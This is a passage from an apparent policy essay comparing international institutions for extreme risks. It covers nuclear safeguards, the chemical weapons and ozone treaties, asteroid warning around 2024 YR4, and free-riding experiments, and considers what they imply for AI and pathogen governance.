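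Baruch fought hardest over the veto, which was probably the wrong issue. A Security Council vote could not have forced a great power to give up a bomb, and Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the only real sanction would have been a threat of war.

In December 1946 ten countries voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions were understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

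### Why the plan failed

Some historians blame Baruch for the plan's failure. The survey and the emphasis on punishment made the plan much harder for Moscow to accept, and one view is that Baruch designed it as propaganda and expected Moscow to refuse. An article by Los Alamos National Laboratory contrasts the plan with the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

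Others doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Historians think the Soviet government expected the Gromyko Plan to fail and proposed it for publicity, and perhaps to learn about the American programme.

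Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Relations between the two countries were worsening, and by mid-1946 the American government had given up hope and was negotiating for show. This seems the best explanation. A fairer offer would have tested Soviet intentions better, but the Soviet documents give little reason to think it would have succeeded.

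The episode casts some doubt on Ord's hope that a crisis could make a strong institution inevitable. In 1946 a terrible war had just ended, the danger was obvious, and prominent scientists were campaigning for control. These conditions made a radical idea official American policy within months but did not produce an agreement. AI governance researchers mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), though some value it for widening the range of ideas governments will discuss.

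### The narrower agency of 1957

President Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan in a speech to the UN in December 1953. Countries would share civilian nuclear technology, and an international agency would check that nobody diverted it to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to do this. It owned no mines or enrichment plants, and countries that already had nuclear weapons kept their arsenals.

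At first the agency checked only particular plants and materials, usually because a supplier insisted. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and must put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

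Safeguards work much like an audit. A government declares its nuclear material and the design of each plant. Inspectors then count, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras behind to cover the time between visits. For each plant they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg, it should have 105 kg left. If inspectors find only 97 kg, the missing 8 kg would be serious, because the IAEA treats that amount as roughly enough for one bomb. The equivalent for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

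The audit is less reliable at very large plants. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A measurement error of 1% there would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors also depend on cameras and on watching the process.

### What inspectors caught and missed

In 1992, IAEA samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and the agency reported the country to the Security Council. Inspectors had detected the violation 14 years before North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, but other governments failed to stop the weapons program.

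South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency later checked its records and nuclear material. But the government had already decided to disarm, so the agency only had to confirm that it had done so.

The worst failure was in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited declared buildings at the Tuwaitha nuclear complex while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme, partly at the same site. The inspectors were auditing declared material, so they could not find a programme that Iraq had left out of its declaration. The IAEA also missed Libya's secret programme and a reactor that Syria was building until Israel bombed it in 2007.

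After Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme was discovered, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and collect dust from undeclared sites, where traces of uranium can survive a thorough cleaning. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran applied it for some years without ever ratifying it.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

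In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). On 12 June, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined in.

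Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June under a new law. IAEA (2025) reported that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the bombing had not damaged, but not to the damaged ones. A new war stopped all fieldwork in February 2026. The agency managed a routine visit to the Bushehr nuclear power plant around the start of June, according to IAEA (2026).

Later that month the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that an interim deal between the United States and Iran gave inspectors access. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Reuters, 2026) notes that Iran's deputy foreign minister had just said there were no plans to let them in. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors again visited only Bushehr in the quarter before the board's November meeting.

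The IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency has lost track of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At that purity, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg the agency counts as one bomb's worth. The IAEA normally aims to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of such material within about a month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check this stock for 17 months.

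Iran and its critics disagree about who is to blame. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the November board meeting that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). He had earlier called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". The European Union replied in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) that no technical obstacle prevents inspections and that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

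The bombing explains why inspections stopped, and Iran may reasonably fear that telling inspectors where its uranium is would help somebody bomb it. But Iran still has a legal duty to report the material. The bombing may also do lasting damage elsewhere, because a government that thinks declared sites will become targets has a reason to declare less.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted no. The last such report, in 2006, led to a series of sanctions, but this time Russia and China are likely to veto any action, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

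Baruch had worried about this, and diplomats have since found a partial way around the veto. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran suspended UN sanctions but let them return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore veto further relief but not the sanctions' return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. It formally restored the sanctions, but Russia and China reject the result, so not every major power enforces them.

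### Destroying chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it applies the same ban to all members, including the most powerful states. Its agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), still has about 500 staff, and its budget has grown somewhat since Rhodes and Kemp surveyed it in 2019.

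A new member must declare any chemical weapons and the factories that made them. Inspectors check the declaration, seal the stores and watch the destruction, often living near the plant for months. They also visit a sample of the thousands of commercial sites that handle chemicals with possible military uses. A pesticide factory, for example, must account for certain ingredients that could also go into nerve agents.

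Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, which they were originally due to destroy by 2007. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, 16 years late, but members destroyed every declared stockpile under inspection.

Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. As with the Iranian sanctions, the process goes ahead unless enough governments object. Three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member executive council must vote within 12 hours to stop it. No member has ever asked for one, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite retaliation.

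The Chemical Weapons Convention covers newly invented chemicals unusually well. It lists specific chemicals, but it bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, so a government cannot escape the ban by inventing a new poison.

### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. The United States and Russia agreed on a disarmament plan, and Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had carried these out of the country by June 2014, during a civil war. Their removal depended on the American threat and on Russian pressure.

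Inspectors found traces of chemical agents that Syria had not declared, and Syrian forces kept using chlorine and sarin. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for several attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Russia then used its Security Council veto to end the investigation.

No OPCW member has a veto. In 2018 members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name those responsible for attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither step forced President Bashar al-Assad to give up the remaining weapons. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government invited inspectors in, and the OPCW said more than 100 sites might need checking.

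Verified destruction of a declared stockpile therefore does not prove that a country has no chemical weapons. The OPCW confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared. Six months later, someone used a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy in England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has the best results of these treaties and the least intrusive inspection. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Every UN member has joined, and production of the chemicals it originally covered has fallen by about 99%. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

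The Montreal Protocol's trade rules gave outsiders a reason to join. Members agreed to stop trading CFCs with non-members, and later extended the import ban to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each new member therefore made staying out more expensive.

Poorer countries still had good reason to hesitate, since rich ones had caused most of the damage. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply. In 1990, members created a fund to pay the additional cost of switching, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. Rich and poor countries held equal numbers of seats on its committee. China and India joined the treaty soon afterwards, and every country has now done so. The fund has approved more than $4 billion.

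Industry could also replace CFCs at a tolerable cost. Only a few companies made most of them, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. The American government calculated that controls would benefit the country even if it acted alone, so the temptation to free-ride was much weaker than it is with climate change.

The first version of the treaty only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. As the science and the substitutes improved, members agreed to a full phase-out by 2000, then brought the deadline forward to 1996. They could tighten these limits by the vote that Wilson admired, without each parliament ratifying the change. But adding a new chemical required ratification. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so members had to negotiate a separate amendment in 2016 to reduce them.

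Governments report their own CFC production, but measurements of the air can reveal emissions they don't report. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, the authorities there cracked down, and emissions fell again. Because the gas had spread across borders, scientists could detect the problem without inspecting factories.

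### Which conditions hold for newer dangers

These treaties worked best when inspectors had something physical to measure, powerful states gave up little they valued, and countries outside them gained by joining. Chemical weapons were of limited use to countries that had nuclear ones, and CFCs had substitutes. Governments that own nuclear weapons see no substitute for them, so the IAEA has mainly kept other countries from getting them.

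| Condition | AI | Engineered pathogens | Unknown risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something scarce to count or measure | Partly, in advanced chips | Barely | Impossible to say in advance |
| Little loss for powerful states | No | Yes for weapons, less so for research | Impossible to say in advance |
| A benefit for those who join | Possible, through access to chips and models | Possible, through vaccines and equipment | Possible, through shared warnings |
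| Rules that members can update | Possible | Possible | Essential |

AI meets the first condition only in part. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear energy, which uses well-defined techniques and specific materials found in only some parts of the world. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, since few companies can make them. But *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a system that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1 million four years later. Inspectors might find the largest projects by looking for huge data centres, but stopping others from catching up would be much harder.

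Powerful states would also have a lot to lose from a general limit on AI. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point of diminishing returns for AI, which private companies also develop for profit. A ban on specific uses, such as AI control of nuclear launches, would require governments to give up much less than a general limit and looks closer to the chemical precedent.

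The most promising feature of an AI agreement may be the benefits it could offer members. Ho and colleagues suggest that access to advanced systems could reward countries for accepting safety rules, much as access to civilian nuclear technology did. This could bring in many smaller countries, as the ozone fund did, but would do little to persuade the United States or China, which already have the technology.

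Most governments see little military value in an engineered pathogen that could infect their own population, and the Biological Weapons Convention already bans such weapons, but it has no verification system. Verification would be hard because a dangerous virus can fit in an ordinary freezer and the equipment that makes it also makes vaccines. Controls on companies that sell made-to-order DNA would probably be easier to check than controls on laboratories, though smaller machines that make DNA on site would weaken them.

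For unknown risks, nobody can say what inspectors should count. Governments could still copy the chemical convention's ban on harmful purposes, which covers future inventions, and the ozone treaty's procedure for tightening limits. But a broad ban would not have helped anyone in 1930 foresee that CFCs, then newly introduced as a safe refrigerant, would damage the ozone layer. Scientists worked that out in 1974, and governments took another 13 years to agree on the treaty.

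## Asteroid warning as a working system for one extreme risk

Governments have built an international warning system for asteroids without a treaty or inspectors. In December 2013 the UN General Assembly welcomed a plan for two new groups, which began work in 2014. Observatories, space agencies and individual astronomers in the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) find asteroids and work out whether any could hit Earth. Space agencies in the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) plan how to deflect one that could.

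A subcommittee of the UN's outer space committee had endorsed the plan in Vienna that February. While it was meeting, an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over Chelyabinsk, in Russia. The blast damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured over 1,500 people, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA by a US Air Force colonel. The explosion brought timely publicity to the plan, which specialists had already drafted.

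Neither the warning network nor the planning group (SMPAG) is a UN agency. The Outer Space Institute, a Canadian research group, points out that SMPAG is not part of the UN and is not based on a treaty, although the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) serves as its secretariat. NASA coordinates the network, and the European Space Agency (ESA) chairs SMPAG. By October 2025 the network had 81 members and SMPAG had 20, according to the *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025).

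### From a moving dot to a warning

Astronomers photograph large areas of the sky every night and look for points of light that move against the stars. They send the positions to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which posts them online so that other observers can confirm the discovery. Centres at NASA and ESA, along with an Italian service called NEODyS, then calculate the chance of an impact. Each uses its own methods, and they compare results before announcing a serious risk.

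The estimated chance of an impact often rises before it falls. Suppose an asteroid will cross Earth's path somewhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. If better measurements halve the length of the line and Earth is still on it, the chance doubles to about 2.5%. It keeps rising until a measurement puts Earth off the line, and then it drops to almost nothing.

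The two groups agreed in advance on when to act. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) sets three thresholds.

| Action | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn governments | Over 1% | Over 10 m | No limit | IAWN, through UNOOSA |
| Start planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years | SMPAG |
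| Start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years | Not specified |

The 1% threshold is a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late. If the calculations are sound, about 99 of every 100 asteroids that just reach 1% will miss. The threshold for preparing on the ground is higher because planners need to know roughly where the asteroid would land. The minimum asteroid size for these preparations is low because the Chelyabinsk asteroid did a surprising amount of damage for its size.

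### The alarm over 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024, astronomers using a NASA-funded telescope in Chile found an asteroid that had passed Earth two days earlier. Observers in Arizona, Australia and Japan confirmed it, and it had an official name, 2024 YR4, within 12 hours. All three centres soon found a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032.

| Date | Estimated chance of hitting Earth | What happened |
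|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | Discovery and first calculations |
| 29 January 2025 | 1.3% | IAWN warns UNOOSA and SMPAG |
| 5 February | 1.6% | SMPAG decides it is too early to recommend missions |
| 18 February | 3.1% | NASA's estimate peaks |
| 20 February | Below 1% | New observations move Earth out of the likely path |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN gives the all-clear |

IAWN's notice of 29 January, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), put the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres and said an impact could cause blast damage up to 50 km away. The possible impact zone ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia. UNOOSA passed the warning to every UN member state the next day. Kofler, the UNOOSA official who works with both groups, writes in *Near Earth Asteroids* that the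 office had never sent such a warning before.

By then the asteroid was fading, and only large telescopes could still follow it. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) credits IAWN with helping observers share their plans, so that they could avoid wasting scarce telescope time on duplicate observations while keeping independent checks. The observations from late February ruled out the impact.

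SMPAG had spent months rehearsing for an imaginary asteroid when the real warning came about 2024 YR4. The asteroid arguably met SMPAG's threshold for planning missions, but the group decided on 31 January, and again on 5 February, to wait until 2024 YR4 was about to disappear from view in April or May.

Waiting was sensible, since a few more weeks of observations were likely to settle the matter. But it also shows that reaching an agreed trigger may not lead to immediate action. Borzych describes the thresholds as guidance rather than orders, and the space agencies chose to wait the first time a real asteroid met them. Governments facing a large bill under a tail risk treaty would have a much stronger reason to wait.

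Governments could also have faced a harder decision. IAWN wrote in its notice that the chance of impact might reach "a couple tens of percent" before the asteroid faded from view. Astronomers on the ground could not have checked again until June 2028, so governments might have had to start building a spacecraft without knowing whether they needed it. A NASA team later worked out that a scouting mission could in theory have left in December 2025 and arrived in February 2027. The engineer who led the study told Borzych that nobody can currently prepare such a mission that quickly.

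### A possible hit on the Moon

In *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, NASA announced that Earth was safe and put the chance of the asteroid hitting the Moon at 1.7%. By June 2025 this had risen to 4.3%, higher than the chance of it hitting Earth had ever been.

If asteroid 2024 YR4 had hit the Moon, people on Earth would have been in no direct danger. In *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) expected the impact to leave a crater about a kilometre wide and some debris to escape the Moon's gravity. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) warned that debris could threaten satellites, and noted that planners had generally taken planetary defence to mean protecting only Earth.

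The thresholds do not cover the Moon, and Borzych found that neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had instructions to monitor lunar impacts. IAWN's page on the asteroid, *2024 YR4*, lists only two formal notices, both about the risk to Earth.

A team obtained special time on the James Webb Space Telescope and observed asteroid 2024 YR4 on 18 and 26 February 2026, when it was far too faint for any telescope on the ground. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, calculated that it will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre in 2032. Observers on the ground could not have settled whether it would hit the Moon until two years later. This worked well, but it depended on a few astronomers taking an interest and on the telescope's managers agreeing to help.

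### Why cooperation is easy

No government profits from an asteroid impact, and preventing one does not require anybody to give up a weapon or close an industry. Until astronomers have calculated an orbit precisely, nobody knows which country is in danger. China's space agency took part in both of SMPAG's 2025 meetings, and Pakistan's also attended, as did observers from India's.

The data are also open. At least 63 observatories and other facilities published more than 500 observations of 2024 YR4. An independent astronomer in Japan helped confirm the discovery with a 26 cm telescope. A government that distrusts NASA can compare NASA's figures with ESA's or do the calculation itself, as Japan's space agency did. At the peak, the three centres' estimates of the impact probability ranged from 2.3% to 3.1%, close enough for governments to treat them as the same warning.

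Finally, a few countries can pay for most of the work, and one successful deflection would protect everybody. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. The United States did not need every other country to contribute first, whereas it would for emissions cuts.

Poorer countries have little say in mission planning, because SMPAG accepts only members that can contribute to a space mission. Rhodes and Kemp thought this mattered less than similar inequalities in pandemic policy, partly because any UN member can join the outer space committee. Their view is reasonable for searching the sky but less so for deflection, where the countries at risk may have no spacecraft of their own.

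### Relying on NASA

Letting a few countries pay makes the system dependent on them. NASA funds the telescope that found 2024 YR4, runs one of the three orbit centres and coordinates the network. Rhodes and Kemp warned in 2019 about what might happen if a major partner withdrew. Making UNOOSA the permanent secretariat of SMPAG was partly a precaution against such a withdrawal, but a secretariat could not replace telescopes that lost their funding.

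NASA sent recorded presentations to SMPAG's October 2025 meeting instead of attending, probably because the US government was shut down. If the US left permanently, ESA could keep calculating orbits, but it would have fewer observations to work with.

Parts of the system already have little backup. The Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico collapsed in 2020, leaving NASA's Goldstone radar in California as the only usable one for this asteroid. Goldstone's staff did not learn that the asteroid mattered until it was too far away for the radar to observe. Borzych reports that Arecibo could have determined the orbit by 2 January 2025 as precisely as other telescopes did by May, and might well have prevented the public alarm.

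Staffing is another weak point. When wildfires closed NASA's orbit centre that January, one analyst, Davide Farnocchia, kept the work on 2024 YR4 going from home in Idaho. Borzych recommended more staff for NASA's small planetary defence office because two new observatories should find about ten times as many objects as astronomers find now. One of them, the NEO Surveyor space telescope, will launch in September 2027 at the earliest.

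### Who could order a deflection?

No one has the agreed authority to order an asteroid deflection mission. SMPAG can recommend one, but it cannot make a government launch a spacecraft or stop one from doing so. In 2016, as the group was preparing to take legal advice, Drube and Harris asked in *Legal Issues in Planetary Defense* which level of the UN could authorise a deflection. Governments have still not settled the question. By October 2025, SMPAG's plan for responding to a credible threat was still a draft, and ten space agencies, including those of China, Japan and Russia, had not appointed anyone to its legal group.

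This could matter a great deal because a deflection can go wrong. If a spacecraft pushed an asteroid too weakly, it might move the impact point along the danger zone instead of off the planet. With 2024 YR4, a failed mission could in principle have moved the impact from West Africa to India. India would want a say in whether to attempt the mission, and compensation if it failed. The country with the spacecraft might decide alone because no one else could act in time.

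For a very large asteroid, or one that astronomers find late, a nuclear explosion may be the only way to deliver enough energy. Koplow's *Possible Use of a Nuclear Explosive Device in a Planetary Defense Mission* sets out the two main legal obstacles. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit or station them in space, though a device on its way to an asteroid is arguably neither a weapon nor stationed anywhere. But the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 also prohibits "any other nuclear explosion" in space, whatever its purpose.

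*Planetary Defense* (2018), a law journal article, considers several ways around these bans. States could withdraw from the treaties or agree to suspend them, or a government could plead necessity. The Security Council could also authorise the explosion, but any permanent member could veto this. The article also discusses the fear that asteroids could become a pretext for developing or keeping nuclear weapons.

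If a large asteroid were certain to hit, governments would probably set the law aside. The decision would be harder if there were a 5% chance of impact in 15 years' time, especially if one country wanted to test a nuclear device in space first. SMPAG has made little progress on the question, and in October 2025 its study of the nuclear option was still a collection of existing literature.

### If the asteroid hits

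Planning for the aftermath is the least developed part of the system. Under the thresholds, preparation on the ground should begin at a 10% chance of impact, but they don't specify who should begin it. For an asteroid the size of 2024 YR4, measured at about 60 metres with the Webb telescope, general disaster agencies would mainly need to evacuate the area and care for survivors.

Evacuation would not prevent the harvest failures that could follow the impact of an asteroid more than a kilometre wide. 2024 YR4 did test the warning system, but it could have devastated only a city and did not threaten civilisation.

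Even telling people where the danger lay proved difficult. NASA chose not to publish a map of the possible impact zone while the odds of impact were so low. An amateur put one online, and a newspaper redrew it to include several more countries. A government trying to organise an evacuation would have to correct errors like that quickly.

### Asteroids compared with dangers that people create

A government developing a biological weapon can hide the work from inspectors or move it in response to a warning, which makes it harder to monitor than an asteroid. Open data would also be much harder to get, because outsiders cannot check a secret laboratory as they can check an orbit. An AI company also has a commercial reason to dispute a warning about its own product.

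Astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact from measurements and well-tested physics, but no comparable method exists for engineered pathogens or advanced AI. Even for the Brookhaven accelerator, physicists' upper limits on the chance of a catastrophe were far apart. A rule requiring governments to act at a 1% probability would be of little use if experts could not agree whether the probability was 0.01% or 10%.

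Governments could still copy some of the procedures: agreeing in advance who receives a warning, having several teams assess the evidence separately, and holding regular exercises. These would suit a new disease that was already spreading, because doctors in many countries could measure it. They could also help with serious AI incidents, but only if companies reported their own failures.

The record on deflection is less encouraging. More than a decade after founding the two groups, governments have not settled who may act against an asteroid, even though no country caused the danger or wants it. They may see no hurry, since no dangerous asteroid is known to be on its way. Agreeing on who could shut down another country's laboratory or AI project would be much harder, because that country would usually have a reason to refuse.

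## Why governments would join or refuse

Asteroid defence is cheap enough for NASA to pay for much of it. Protection against most other extreme risks costs far more or needs many countries to act, so each government has a reason to let the others pay, which economists call free-riding.

### Who would pay?

An invented example shows how strong the temptation is. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world $1,000 trillion, roughly nine years of its economic output. A protection programme costs $20 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of the catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. That makes the programme worth 0.0001 × $1,000 trillion, or $100 billion a year, five times its cost.

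A state that would bear 25% of the loss gains $25 billion a year from the programme and would fund it alone if nobody else contributed, but a state that would bear 2% gains only $2 billion a year and would not.

Now suppose states share the cost in proportion to what each stands to lose. The small state pays $400 million for a benefit of $2 billion, but it would gain more by leaving. If the programme shrinks by the 2% that this state used to fund, the state saves $400 million and loses only $40 million of its benefit. The large state would save $5 billion by leaving but lose $6.25 billion, so it stays.

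With these numbers, staying is worthwhile only for a state that bears more than 20% of the loss. If each state's share of the loss matched its share of world output, only the United States, with about a quarter of output, would qualify.

The example also leaves out future people, and the living can save money at their expense. Some evidence supports Day's point that people respond weakly to scale. In a 1992 study that the Global Priorities Project cites, three groups said they would pay $80, $78 and $88 to save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds, respectively, from drowning in oil ponds. A government whose voters think this way earns little extra credit for preventing the largest disasters.

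Governments can be deterred from free-riding. The ozone treaty did this by making it costly to stay outside. But other kinds of problem need different kinds of cooperation.

### How many countries have to act

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods partly by whose effort determines the result. It can be whoever does the most ("single best effort"), as in asteroid deflection, whoever does the least ("weakest link"), as in disease eradication, or everyone combined ("aggregate effort"), as in emissions cuts. The table classifies other tasks in the same way.

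| Task | Type | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deflecting an asteroid | Single best effort | The capable state acts badly or not at all |
| Developing a vaccine against a new virus | Single best effort | Everyone waits for someone else to pay |
| Keeping engineered viruses inside laboratories | Weakest link | One country has a careless laboratory |
| Avoiding nuclear war | Weakest link, among nuclear-armed states | One of them attacks |
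| Limiting climate change | Aggregate effort | Large emitters do too little |
| Storing food for years without summers | Aggregate effort | Governments rely on each other's reserves |
| Finding a way to make advanced AI safe | Single best effort | Nobody finds it in time |
| Getting every developer to use it | Weakest link | One developer skips it to save time |

Pandemics and AI each fall under two types, so it is too simple to assign each hazard to a single type. For example, a rich country could develop a vaccine for the whole world and still be unable to make a foreign laboratory secure its pathogen samples.

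When a weakest-link problem persists, it is often because some countries lack the means to do their part, more than because they are selfish. Smallpox was still spreading in poor countries long after rich ones had eliminated it, and the last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Rich countries had good reason to help pay for vaccination elsewhere, because no country could safely stop vaccinating until every country had eliminated the disease. The same reasoning supports paying for safer laboratories abroad, but it doesn't apply to a government that can afford a safe laboratory and chooses to run a secret one instead.

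The danger with solar geoengineering is that a country does too much. An agreement would therefore have to restrain the most eager country, whereas the usual difficulty is persuading reluctant ones to contribute money. The Global Priorities Project notes that one country could start cooling the planet alone, and that others might try to undo the effect.

### Experiments with real money

Economists and psychologists have tested whether groups cooperate when failure would be disastrous. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group raised €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, each player risked losing all of that money.

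A player who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group went home with €20. When the risk of loss was 90%, a player in a group where nobody paid would have averaged €4. Cooperation was clearly better, yet only five of the ten groups reached the target. At a 50% risk, paying and not paying were worth the same, and one group in ten succeeded. At 10%, a player who didn't pay would have averaged €36, and every group failed.

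A government that puts the yearly risk of some catastrophe at 0.1% has less incentive to help prevent it than that last set of players had, at least if it thinks only a few years ahead. The comparison is imperfect because no player could lose more than €40, while a country would lose everything if humanity went extinct.

Players in Milinski's experiment knew exactly how much money they had to raise to prevent a catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reported that groups could still succeed without knowing how bad the catastrophe would be, but failed when they didn't know the threshold for preventing it. Barrett's models of climate treaties had predicted this failure.

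In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then tested how much uncertainty about a tipping point is too much for groups to cooperate. They put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group 5 cents, but if the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15.

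An expensive chip costs its buyer a net 95 cents, since 5 cents are returned. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of *R* chips, then once a group is within that range, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by 1/*R*. Buying it is worthwhile if 15/*R* is at least 0.95, so the range can be no more than about 15.8 chips.

| Threshold | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledge |
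|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down almost exactly where the theory predicted. In the second row, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. Beyond the dividing line, players also stopped keeping their word, which is a poor sign for agreements that rely on voluntary pledges.

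But the dividing line depends on the size of the loss. If the players had stood to lose €1,500 instead of €15, the same formula would have allowed a range of nearly 1,600 chips. In principle, fear of extinction could hold an agreement together despite enormous scientific uncertainty. But governments would have to feel the difference between a disaster and one a hundred times worse, and the bird study gives little reason to expect that.

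Better warnings help somewhat. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a similar ten-round game with 240 people in Australia. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others at first knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of those received a narrower range halfway through.

| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that raised at least $120 |
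|---|---|
| Exactly $120 from the start | 9 of 10 |
| $0–240 throughout | 3 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $84–156 halfway | 4 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $108–132 halfway | 7 of 10 |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half, but with only ten groups in each version, the gap between seven and three could be chance. Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning raised the $132 that would have made them completely safe, even though that was just $22 per player.

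### Can students stand in for states?

Students' behavior is probably a fair test of the basic incentive but a poor guide to how much governments would contribute. The incentive is similar because a government that can free-ride faces the same calculation.

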